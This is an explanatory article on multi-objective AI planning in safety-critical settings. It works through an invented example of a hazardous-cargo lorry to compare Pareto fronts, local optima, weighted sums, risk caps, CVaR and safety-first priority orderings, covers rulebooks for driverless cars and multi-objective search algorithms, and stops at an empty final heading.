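# AI planning with conflicting objectives in safety-critical settings, and the risk of stopping at a local optimum

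## Plans, conflicting objectives and local optima

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. AI planners route vehicles, schedule power stations, shape radiation treatments and propose military courses of action. Most of these tasks have several objectives, which often conflict. For example, the fastest road through a city may pass the most homes, and the dose that best controls a tumour may also harm the healthy tissue around it. There is usually a deadline too, so planners often return a plan that is good enough, without proof that it is the best. A search that stops early may stop at a local optimum, which is a plan better than similar plans but worse than some very different one. Where lives depend on the plan, stopping there can lead to injuries and deaths that a better plan would have avoided.

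### What a planner takes in and returns

A planner starts from a model of the relevant facts and how each possible action changes them. Its users supply one or more objectives, a deadline, and limits that no plan may break. These limits can come from the law. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 397.67 Motor carrier responsibility for routing* (2011) requires carriers of certain hazardous cargo to avoid heavily populated areas, tunnels and narrow streets unless they have no practicable alternative. The planner produces a plan, which is either a sequence of actions or a rule that gives an action for each situation. A plan is feasible if it breaks none of the limits.

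*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives a small example in which a package must get from Paris to London. The model contains cities, trucks and packages, and a "drive" action that moves a truck between connected cities. The three-step plan is to load the package, drive the truck and unload the package. The paper's test tasks were far bigger, including a puzzle that involved stacking up to 477 blocks, with plans of more than 1,000 steps. Given thirty minutes per task, the best specialised planning program solved 234 of 360 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, solved 245, so "AI planner" now has to cover both kinds of system.

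In the Paris example every action has a certain result. A dam operator has no such luck, because rain may or may not come, and a fixed sequence of gate openings would soon be out of date. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the standard model for such cases. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. The reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. A plan π is a rule that gives an action for each state, and its value is

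V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E is the average over everything that might happen, each r is the reward list for one step, and γ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since each r is a list, V(π) is a list as well. For the dam it might hold energy produced, irrigation water delivered and floods avoided.

With a single objective, either one of two plans has the higher value or they tie. When there are several objectives, one plan may produce more energy while another avoids more floods, and we can't tell from the values alone which plan is better. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering.

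### What makes a setting safety-critical

In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), Knight defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy valuable property or damage the environment. He includes electricity supply, transport control and emergency dispatch alongside aircraft and nuclear reactors. One of his examples is the London ambulance service, which switched its whole area to computer-aided dispatch on 26 October 1992. The system worked at first but became almost unusable as demand rose during the day, and Knight thinks it likely that deaths or injuries followed.

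Knight also includes software that engineers use at the design stage, so a program that miscalculates the stresses in a bridge is safety-critical even though it never touches the bridge. The definition in *Safety Critical*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, is narrower and covers failures that could "directly" cause death or serious harm. A planner that only proposes a route or a treatment for a person to approve fits that wording poorly. Knight's definition suits planners better, because a plan always does good or harm through the person or machine that carries it out.

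Both definitions are based on failure, but a planner can do harm without failing in the ordinary sense. The software may run exactly as its designers intended, stay within every limit, and still return a plan with several times the risk of another feasible plan.

### A lorry with five possible plans

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic short. A driverless lorry must carry a toxic chemical across a city. Each plan has a time T, in minutes, and a risk R, in expected deaths per million journeys. Lower is better for both. Exactly five plans are feasible.

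| Plan | Time T (minutes) | Risk R (expected deaths per million journeys) | Plans that dominate it | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 80 | none | yes |
| B | 40 | 50 | none | yes |
| C | 55 | 42 | none | yes |
| D | 70 | 10 | none | yes |
| E | 60 | 60 | B and C | no |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E because it is 20 minutes quicker and has 10 fewer expected deaths per million journeys. C also dominates E. A is riskier than E and D is slower, so neither dominates it. Anyone who cares only about time and risk can drop E without deciding how to trade one against the other.

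No feasible plan dominates A, B, C or D. Their objective values, (30, 80), (40, 50), (55, 42) and (70, 10), make up the Pareto front. A is the quickest plan and D is the safest, so no single plan minimises both objectives. *Influence of Routing and Speed Limits on Optimal Solutions* (2026), a study of traffic emissions, calls such objectives conflicting. Choosing among the four plans requires a preference, which people can express as a weight on each objective, a limit on one of them, or a priority ordering.

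The safety gained per extra minute varies along the front. Going from A to B adds 10 minutes and removes 30 expected deaths per million journeys. Going from B to C adds 15 minutes and removes only 8, while going from C to D adds another 15 and removes 32. Real fronts can be just as uneven. In *Progressive Lower Bound Evaluation for Urban Road Renovation Scheduling* (2026), the schedule with the least traffic delay had a high risk of late starts. Accepting about 11% more delay cut that risk roughly elevenfold. Cutting the risk by a further factor of three tripled the delay.

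Routing hazardous cargo is a standard test problem in the research literature. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) sets the haulier's interest in time, distance or fuel against the harm an accident would do to people and the environment. US law specifies roughly how much extra distance a reduction in risk can justify. Under *§ 397.71 Federal standards* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), a State or tribe that wants to move non-radioactive hazardous cargo onto another route must first compare the risks. If the current route carries at least 50 percent more risk to the public than the detour, the change may go ahead. If it is riskier by less than that, the detour may add no more than 25 miles or 25 percent to the affected part of the trip, whichever is shorter. If the detour is no safer, the rule forbids the change.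 For the invented lorry, a move from A to B would be allowed outright, since A's risk of 80 is 60 percent more than B's 50. A move from B to C would depend on the extra distance, since B's risk is about 19 percent more than C's 42.

### Good enough, best, and best nearby

Satisficing means accepting a plan because it meets set thresholds, without seeking the best. The word comes from the economist Herbert Simon, whose *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978) describes a search that ends at the first option to reach the chooser's level of aspiration. If the lorry's operator asks for at most 60 minutes and at most 55 expected deaths per million journeys, both B and C qualify, and a satisficing planner returns whichever it finds first. Planning researchers often require even less. In the "satisficing planning" that Corrêa and colleagues tested, any valid plan counts as a success,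 so E would count too.

A plan can be called "best" only relative to a score. If the operator wants the lowest risk among plans of at most 70 minutes, D is the global optimum, the feasible plan with the best score. A local optimum is a plan with a better score than every plan near it, though a distant plan may be better still. Which plans count as near depends on the changes the search tries. Suppose it alters one stretch of road at a time. It moves from A to B to C, and the risk falls from 80 to 50 to 42. The only plans one change away from C are B and E, and both are riskier. D takes a bypass on the far side of the city, and every route between C and D uses a tunnel that is closed to toxic loads. The search therefore stops at C, which has more than four times the risk of D. Because it compares C only with nearby plans, it cannot detect that a better one exists farther away.

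Some problems contain no such traps. A problem is convex if every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, and if the cost at each point on that line is no higher than the matching blend of the costs at its ends. In a convex problem every local optimum is also global, and the proof, which eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* gives, takes only a few lines. Let x be a local optimum, y any other feasible point, and f the cost. Move a small fraction θ of the way from x towards y, to a point z. Convexity gives

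f(z) − f(x) ≤ θ · (f(y) − f(x)).

If θ is small enough, z is near x, so the left side cannot be negative. Then the right side cannot be negative either, so the objective value at y is at least as high as at x.

A non-convex problem has no such guarantee, and can have local optima worse than the global one. The lorry's problem is non-convex because a lorry cannot drive 40 percent of one route and 60 percent of another at the same time. In their lecture slides, *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe answer "generally, no" to the question of whether one can solve an optimisation problem, with convex problems as the exception. They add that an approximate answer often does no harm, but this is less reassuring when the cargo is toxic. FICO, which sells the Xpress optimisation software, tells customers that for general nonlinear problems, two of its solvers guarantee only a solution better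 than its immediate neighbours. Other local optima may lie far away or in disconnected parts of the feasible region.

### Three ways to fall short

People often run together three faults in a plan that have different causes and different cures.

E is a dominated plan. A planner can establish this by comparing E with B or C, without any judgement about values. If it keeps a list of the plans it has found, it can discard E automatically, provided B or C is on the list.

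When the aim is the lowest risk within 70 minutes, C is a local optimum but not the global one. A dominance check would not reveal this, because no plan dominates C. If the operator instead wanted the quickest plan with a risk of at most 45, C would be the global optimum. When C does fall short, the remedy is more search, or a search that can make bigger changes.

A has a different defect, which is that it carries eight times the risk of D. It is the quickest plan, so a planner that minimises time alone will find it and can prove that it is optimal. Because the planner has already solved its problem exactly, more computing power would not help, and someone has to change the objectives instead.

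Ordinary navigation is a real case of this last fault. Routing software usually minimises time or distance and ignores the pollution that travellers breathe. *Modeling the Travel Time—Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (Avci, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared the fastest routes in New York City with the least polluted ones for about 790,000 pairs of origins and destinations. The cleaner routes cut exposure to traffic-related fine particles by about 38% and increased travel time by a median of about 28%. The model holds traffic constant, so the figures would shift if many drivers changed route at once. The fastest routes in these comparisons were not local optima but the best solutions to an objective that left out health.

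An engineer can also introduce the wrong objectives through the numbers they pick. Hayes and colleagues describe a common practice in which engineers combine all the objectives into one score, run the planner, and adjust the score until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer sees only the plans that a few scores produce, and the one they accept may be arbitrarily far from what the users would have chosen from the full range. As an example, they cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined score and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of scoring the same two aims and found control rules that performed better than those of the first.

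A single plan can have all three faults, and curing one may leave the others in place.

### Why the exact best plan is often out of reach

If a planner has b choices at each of n steps, there are bⁿ possible sequences. Two choices at each of 10 junctions give 1,024 routes, 20 junctions give about a million, and 50 give about 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need more than 35 years to check all the routes through 50 junctions. The number of possible plans grows in the same way when each plan is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. With 3 actions available in each of 20 situations, there are about 3.5 billion different rules.

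A large number of options does not by itself make a problem hard, however. The quickest route through a junction must begin with the quickest way of reaching that junction, so a program can discard every slower way of getting there and all the routes that begin with it. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method for finding shortest paths, works this way. Avci and colleagues combined time and exposure into one number for each road and ran the algorithm on a map of Miami with 4,103 junctions. A query took about 30 milliseconds on one core of a laptop processor.

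The shortcut works less well when time and risk have to stay separate. A slow but safe way of reaching a junction may be the start of the plan that people end up wanting, so the program has to keep it alongside the fast one. In the worst case it can discard nothing. Suppose the lorry can take 1 extra minute at the first junction to remove 1 unit of risk, 2 minutes at the second to remove 2 units, and that both numbers keep doubling at each later junction. Every combination of choices gives a different total time, and every extra minute removes exactly one unit of risk, so no plan dominates any other. After 20 junctions the Pareto front has 1,048,576 points. Real road networks usually leave fewer plans to keep, but the worst case is why the multi-objective version of Dijkstra's algorithm in *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026), which handles distance, travel time, tolls,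 traffic lights and turns, takes exponential time.

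## Safety as a weight, a limit or a first priority

The lorry's operator still has to choose among four plans: A (30 minutes, 80 expected deaths per million journeys), B (40, 50), C (55, 42) and D (70, 10). The operator can use a weight, a limit or a priority ordering to choose, but these methods can lead to different choices from the same four plans.

### Adding time and risk together

A weighted sum is a single score that multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With two objectives only the ratio of the weights matters, so the lorry needs just one weight, w, and the planner minimises

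wT + R

Here w is the extra risk, in expected deaths per million journeys, that the operator would accept to save one minute.

| Plan | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **200** | 140 | 110 |
| B | 210 | **130** | 90 |
| C | 262 | 152 | 97 |
| D | 290 | 150 | **80** |

A wins if w exceeds 3, B if w lies between 4/3 and 3, and D if w is below 4/3.

Any such weight sets how much travel time counts the same as a life, even if the engineer thinks of it as a tuning parameter. At w = 2, one death counts the same as 500,000 minutes of driving, or 347 days, so saving a minute on each of a million journeys would justify two deaths. These trade-offs can be absurd if nobody works them out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driverless cars to maximise a score. For some of the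 scores, it calculated the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying put. Even under the most cautious of these, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would have scored better by driving than by staying put. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no standard that defines safety in a form engineers could put into a score. Many of the scores it covers penalise only actual collisions, not near misses.

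Objectives measured in different units also make weights hard to choose. According to *An Improved Multi-Objective Programming with Augmented ε-Constraint Method*, the weighted sum is the most common method in hazardous-waste routing, and planners must first put the objectives on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its lowest achievable value. For the lorry, that gives T/30 + R/10. The seemingly neutral choice of equal weights on these two terms amounts to w = 1/3, which treats a death as equivalent to nearly six years of driving. If the 30-minute route closed, the divisor for time would become 40 and w would drop to 1/4, even though nobody's values had changed.

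### Why no weight selects C

C does not rank first at any weight w, although no other plan dominates it. It ranks above B only if w is less than 8/15 (about 0.53), and above D only if w is greater than 32/15 (about 2.13).

C never gets the best score, whatever the weight, because it lies above the straight line from B to D on a graph of time against risk. At 55 minutes, halfway along, the line is at a risk of 30, while C is at 42. For any weight, the score at the halfway point is the average of B's and D's scores, and C's score is 12 higher. At least one of B and D must score no more than their average, so at least one of them beats C. The same argument rules out any plan that lies above a straight line between two others, so finer tuning of the weights cannot help.

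The weighted maximum, or Chebyshev score, avoids this. It gives each plan the largest of its weighted objectives instead of their sum:

max(aT, R)

With a = 0.8, A scores 80, B scores 50, C scores 44 and D scores 56, so C wins with the lowest score. It wins for any a between 0.6 and about 0.91. This score favours balanced plans, and every plan on the Pareto front wins for some choice of weights. However, a plan can tie with one that dominates it. For example, a plan with a time of 55 and a risk of 44 would also score 44, even though C dominates it. The usual fix is to add a tiny multiple of T + R to the score.

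Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, measured how much this matters for moving robots. In their simplest test, a robot goes around two obstacles and trades the length of its path against its distance from them. With 200 random sets of weights for each score, the weighted sum found 9 distinct solutions and the weighted maximum found 17. On a map of 1,000 points, with closeness to obstacles added up along the path, the counts were 11 and 40, and the weighted sum missed some ways around the obstacles. The gap was smaller in a simulation of a car on a three-lane road, where the counts were 22 and 29.

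Minimising a weighted maximum takes more computing than minimising a weighted sum. Dijkstra's algorithm can minimise the sum, but with the maximum, the best way to reach a point depends on the rest of the route, so the planner must keep several partial routes to each point. Wilde and colleagues proved that finding the best path is then NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. On maps of 2,000 points, however, keeping up to 50 partial routes per point gave almost optimal paths in under three seconds. That was about 250 times as long as Dijkstra's algorithm took, but adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut the time to under half a second.

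The weighted maximum can also stay the same when a plan becomes much safer. At a = 0.8, C's score of 44 comes entirely from its time. Cutting C's risk from 42 to zero would leave the score at 44, apart from a tiny change in the tie-breaking term.

### Capping the risk

An operator who doesn't want to put a value on lives can set a limit instead. The planner then minimises T subject to R ≤ 45. C and D qualify, and C is quicker, so the planner returns C. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* gives the general form, known as the ε-constraint method, which minimises one objective fⱼ(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ for each of the others. The operator can reach every plan on the front by moving the limit. A limit from 10 up to 42 gives D, from 42 up to 50 gives C, from 50 up to 80 gives B, and 80 or more gives A. Below 10 no plan qualifies, and the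 operator needs another method.

A limit has the drawback of treating all risks below it as equal. With the limit at 45, the planner ignores how much safer D is than C. A small change in the limit can also cause a large change in the plan. Lowering the limit from 50 to 49 replaces B with C, which is much slower and only a little safer.

Where actions have uncertain results, the standard version is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and probabilities of the ordinary model, and adds a cost c to each step alongside the reward r. The planner looks for the plan that maximises

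E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where d is the cap. There can be several costs, each with its own cap.

A planner that may choose at random can meet a cap on average risk even though most journeys exceed it. Suppose it sends seven lorries in eight by B and the rest by D. The average risk is exactly 45, which meets the cap, but seven journeys in eight run at a risk of 50. The average time is 43.75 minutes, about 11 minutes less than C. The best plan for a constrained Markov decision process can require this kind of randomness. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note that the best plans for these processes lack many of the convenient properties that plans have under a single score.

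### When an average hides a disaster

The lorry's risk R is an average, which can hide what kind of accident to expect. For example, under an invented plan F, 42 journeys in a million end in an accident that kills one person, while under another invented plan, G, one journey in a million ends in a leak that kills 42.

| Measure | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per million journeys | 42 | 42 |
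| Chance of a fatal accident | 42 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Average deaths in the worst one-in-a-million journeys | 1 | 42 |

Both plans meet a cap of 45 expected deaths, but a chance constraint, which caps the probability of harm, favours G. If the operator allows at most 10 fatal accidents per million journeys, only G passes, because the constraint counts every fatal accident equally, however many people it kills.

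Chance constraints work well when missing a target is equally bad however far one misses it, as with some deadlines. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, planned for a simulated care-home robot that must deliver water to staff by a set time and may entertain residents if it has time to spare. One stretch of corridor takes 15 seconds on 80% of trips and 90 seconds on the rest, when it is crowded. With a 40-second deadline, the robot would be late one time in five, even though the average trip takes 30 seconds. Their method therefore guarantees a minimum probability of finishing on time and, within that limit, maximizes the reward from entertaining residents. It has to track elapsed time in every state, which multiplies the number of states, so it first discards actions that look unpromising when time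 is treated as an average.

For harm that varies in size, planners can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the definition for a random harm X and a level α between 0 and 1:

CVaR_α(X) = min over β of { β + E[max(X − β, 0)] / (1 − α) }

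The number β separates ordinary outcomes from extreme ones, and the fraction is the average amount by which the extreme ones exceed β. The last row of the table shows CVaR with α = 0.999999. Capping that measure at 10 deaths would rule out G but allow F.

The result depends heavily on α. If the operator averages over the worst one in 10,000 journeys instead, the tail includes every accident under both plans. F and G then both average 0.42 deaths, and the difference disappears again.

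### Safety first

With a priority ordering, the planner first minimises R, then minimises T among the plans tied for the lowest R. This requires no weight or limit. In the lorry example, it always returns D.

It would do the same no matter how little safety D gained or how long D took. A plan that took 700 minutes with a risk of 9.9 would replace D, adding more than ten hours to each journey to prevent a tenth of a death per million journeys. Time matters only when two risks are exactly equal, which is rare when risk is a measured quantity. Some problems produce ties naturally. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, look for the plan with the fewest expected steps among those with the best possible chance of reaching a target. If several plans are certain to reach it, the expected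 number of steps decides between them.

Elsewhere, designers add a tolerance so that small differences in safety count as ties, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose the operator compares plans in pairs and treats risks within 35 of each other as equal. B beats C, because their risks differ by 8 and B is quicker. C beats D, because their risks differ by 32 and C is quicker. But D beats B, because their risks differ by 40 and D is safer, so the planner has no best plan.

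Measuring risk from a fixed threshold removes the circle. With a threshold of 45, each plan's excess risk is max(R − 45, 0), which is 35 for A, 5 for B and zero for both C and D. C and D tie on safety, and C wins on time. A limit of 45 gives the same answer, but the two methods differ when no plan is safe enough. With a threshold of 5, D wins because it has the smallest excess, whereas a limit of 5 would rule out all four plans. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. Every objective except the last has a threshold and counts as satisfied once the plan reaches it.

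### Rulebooks for driverless cars

A driverless car has many more than two objectives, and they don't always have a single order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the system they built for cars at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them, and each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it. The rule against hitting people, for instance, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly.

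If every rule has its own rank, this is an ordinary priority ordering. But two rules can share a rank, or have no ranking relative to each other, which leaves some outcomes incomparable until a developer adds more priorities.

Changing the order of a self-driving car's priorities can change which vehicle it hits. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second register two vehicles that appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that path left more room to brake. When a rule against at-fault collisions ranked above the rule against other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The company's cars used about 15 rules, but the team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts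 or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They wanted national or global regulation to settle the safety and liability priorities.

The original rulebooks judged outcomes after the fact. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the 2019 paper, extended them to planning by giving each rule a measure of risk and a threshold, and proved that the resulting preferences are never circular. An example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A car approaches pedestrians on a pavement at 15 metres per second. The chance of a collision is 0.1% if the car keeps its speed. It rises to 1% if the car slows gently, because some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, but the impact would be less severe. Braking hard or moving a metre out of the lane would avoid any collision.

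With a chance constraint that allows collisions 0.1% of the time, the car keeps its speed. With a stricter one, it brakes or swerves, depending on the tolerance for leaving the lane. If the constraint applies only to the worst case, and permits a gentle impact but not a full-speed one, the car slows gently, even though this makes a collision ten times as likely.

Priorities can also vary with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) sorts rules into groups whose order can change with the driving context, and adds a program that swaps the groups' priorities to fit people's judgements of sample journeys.

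A strict ordering is slow to compute. With L levels of priority, the planner has to solve L + 1 optimisation problems in sequence at every step, and a car may need a new plan ten times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weighted sum, with very different weights for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The team, mostly from Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, tested it in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenes. The median solve took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104.

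To gain this speed, the planner gives up strict priority for safety, so a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small breach of a safety rule. The planner also squares each breach before weighting it, so the smallest breaches add almost no penalty. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's average compliance was almost the same as that of the human drivers in the recordings, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower.

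Weights can sometimes reproduce the strict ordering, but the right weight depends on which plans are available, and on the road those change constantly. For the lorry, any w below 4/3 selects D, the same plan as safety first. If the 700-minute plan is available, w has to be below about 0.00016 to match. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly which weights reproduce a priority ordering in convex problems. Engineers often use ratios such as 100:10:1, but in nine of eleven types of driving scene the calibrated weights were nearly equal. Comfort needed a weight of about 89, where the usual ratios gave it 10. No single weighting stayed correct for a whole simulated drive, and a typical one was already wrong at the next moment the team checked. If breaches are penalised by their square, no finite weight gives the exact answer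 when a rule conflicts with the aims below it.

### Choosing before or after the search

All these methods require people to state their preferences before the planner starts. People can instead choose from a set of good plans afterwards, or adjust their preferences as the search goes on. *A fuzzy robust optimization model*, a study of delivery and return networks, calls these three approaches a priori, a posteriori and interactive, and uses the a posteriori one.

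The advantage of waiting, according to *Chimera*, a method for automated laboratories, is that people can state their preferences knowing what is achievable. An operator who sets a limit of 45 in advance gets C and may never learn about D. Shown all four plans, the same operator might well accept 15 more minutes to cut the risk by three-quarters. But the planner must first compute a whole set of plans, and someone must be there to choose one. That can work for a route planned the day before. In a car that replans ten times a second, nobody can choose each time, so the designers must settle the preferences in advance.

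### One score or several

The theoretical case for a single score rests on four conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s and Shakerinava and colleagues restate. Completeness means the chooser can compare any two options. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers option p to q and q to r also prefers p to r. Independence means that mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change the preference. Continuity means that if q lies between p and r in preference, some gamble between p and r is as good as q. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of one number.

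The theorem doesn't require that number to be a weighted sum of minutes and deaths. A single score could, for instance, rate one accident that kills 42 people as worse than 42 accidents that kill one person each, and so rank F above G.

An operator with many lorries can send half of them by B and half by D, which gives the same average time as C, 55 minutes, with an average risk of 30 instead of 42. If only the totals matter, this split is better than C, so it is not a flaw that the weighted sum never selects C. The argument is weaker for a single shipment, which cannot be split, and for the people who live along route B, who gain nothing from safer journeys elsewhere.

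Supporters of safety first usually reject continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner, who showed that dropping continuity while keeping the other three conditions leads to a list of scores in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues' "Safety First" condition makes an option with any chance of catastrophe, however small, worse than every option that is certain to avoid it. Few people live this way, since anyone who drives to a shop accepts a small chance of death for a small convenience. Strict priority is therefore hard to defend as a description of what people want from a lorry or a car unless it allows some tolerance, and setting that tolerance still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

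The stronger objection to a single score is practical. Someone has to choose the weights, often before knowing which plans they will select, and the total does not show which objective was sacrificed. Designers can reduce the damage by using weights only where a bad weight does little harm. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) does this for a car merging onto a motorway. Avoiding collisions comes first, then not forcing the car behind to brake, then keeping a three-second gap, then comfort. For the top three rules, the planner measures risk with CVaR and moves on to the next rule once the risk is below a threshold. Only the two measures of comfort, acceleration and sharpness of turning, go into a weighted sum, so a poor choice of weight makes the ride less comfortable but cannot override the higher rules.

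## How a planner computes a set of trade-offs

Before an operator can choose among A, B, C and D, a planner has to find all four. Most multi-objective planners find a whole set of plans in one search by storing several values wherever a single-objective planner would store only the best one. A planner could also run a single-objective search many times, with a different weight or limit each time, but many runs would return the same plan, and no weight would produce C.

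### Keeping several costs for each state

*Admissible Heuristics for Multi-Objective Planning* (Geißer, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of a project with several tasks. The team can do each task itself, which takes time but no money, or outsource it, which costs money but takes none of the team's time. Suppose the first task takes the team 1 day or costs £1,000 to outsource, the second takes 2 days or costs £2,000, and the third takes 4 days or costs £4,000.

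A multi-objective graph search builds plans one step at a time. For each state, which here means the set of finished tasks, it stores a list of pairs giving the total days and thousands of pounds so far. After the first task, the list is (1, 0) and (0, 1). The planner then tries both ways of doing the second task from each pair, which gives (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3).

The planner checks every new entry against the others for the same state. If another contractor asked £2,000 for the first task, the entry (0, 1) would dominate (0, 2), and the planner would drop (0, 2) along with every plan that begins that way. Each dropped plan is worse than one that begins with (0, 1), because finishing the project the same way adds the same amounts to both entries. The search ends when no remaining partial plan could lead to a new undominated plan.

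Planners save work by estimating how much the remaining steps will add to each objective, which lets them drop hopeless partial plans early. The estimate must never be too high, or the planner might drop a good plan. The usual multi-objective estimate takes the lowest possible remaining value of each objective separately. In the project example, the team could outsource everything and spend no days, or do everything itself and spend no pounds, so the estimate is always zero for both and rules out nothing. Geißer and colleagues replaced it with a set of values that reflects the trade-off between objectives. Their best method solved a simplified version of the problem first and used its front as a guide. Some of their other methods did not save enough work to justify the extra computing.

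### How the front grows, and how rounding shrinks it

The three tasks allow eight plans, with costs from (7, 0) to (0, 7), and no plan dominates another. If each task took either one day or £1,000, the eight plans would have only four different costs, (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the planner would need only one plan for each. The size of the front therefore depends heavily on how often different plans have the same cost.

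Rounding makes the planner treat nearly equal costs as equal. The planner divides the range of possible spending into equal cells and keeps only the quickest plan in each cell. For every plan it drops, it keeps one that takes no longer and costs less than one cell width more. If the planner rounds after every task, it may later replace that plan too, so the extra cost can accumulate, but after n tasks it is still less than n cell widths.

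If the team will accept a total loss of 1% of the cost of outsourcing everything, each cell's width can be 1/n of that amount, which gives 100n + 1 cells.

| Tasks | Points on the front if all tasks are equal | Points on the front if each task is twice as big as the last | Most plans stored per state with rounding and a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 2,001 |
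| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | 3,001 |

Rounding hardly helps with 10 tasks, but with 30 it replaces a billion plans with about three thousand.

The loss falls on whichever objective the planner rounds, which matters when that objective is safety. The robot planner in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) rounds risk. It sorts partial plans by their probability of breaking a safety rule, in cells of 0.01, and keeps the plan in each cell that does best on the other objective. A plan with no risk can share a cell with one that breaks a safety rule nine times in a thousand, and the planner drops the safe plan if it does worse on the other objective. That may be acceptable for a robot whose risks run to tens of per cent, but the lorry's four plans would all fall into the lowest cell, and the planner would keep only A, the quickest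 and most dangerous. A planner for the lorry could instead round time and keep the safest plan in each cell, so that the loss would be in minutes.

### When actions have uncertain results

When actions can turn out in several ways, the planner stores a set of average costs for each state. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023), in *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, describe how it updates them:

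Q(s, a) = all sums C(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), with v(s′) taken from V(s′)

V(s) = the undominated members of all the sets Q(s, a)

Here C(a) is the list of costs of action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the set of cost lists already stored for s′. For each action, the planner picks one list from the set for each possible next state, averages these lists weighted by probability, and adds C(a). It repeats this for every combination of lists, pools the results for all actions, and discards the results it does not need.

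The paper's example has two actions, each of which reaches a goal half the time and otherwise changes nothing. These could be two ways of freeing a jammed valve, where each attempt takes a minute with one method or uses a litre of fuel with the other. The planner starts with an estimate of (0, 0) for minutes and litres. The first update gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second gives (1.5, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1.5), and the set would keep growing without pruning.

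The two middle entries lie on the line between the outer two, so a planner that is allowed to choose at random can match them by mixing the outer two. Chen and colleagues therefore store only the corners, which here are the outer two entries. The next update gives (1.75, 0) and (0, 1.75). With further updates, the values approach (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average costs of repeating one action until it works.

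Storing only the corners also removes every plan like C, so an operator who has to commit to one plan for a single journey may never see an option they would have preferred.

A planner with several objectives can also keep plans that never finish. When it minimises only one objective, a plan that loops forever has an infinite total, so any plan that ends is better. With two objectives, a lorry that circles its depot forever might take infinite time but carry no risk, and then no plan with any risk would dominate it. Chen and colleagues remove such plans by setting an upper bound on each objective and rejecting any plan that exceeds one. This requires knowing in advance bounds that no useful plan exceeds.

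### A population of plans

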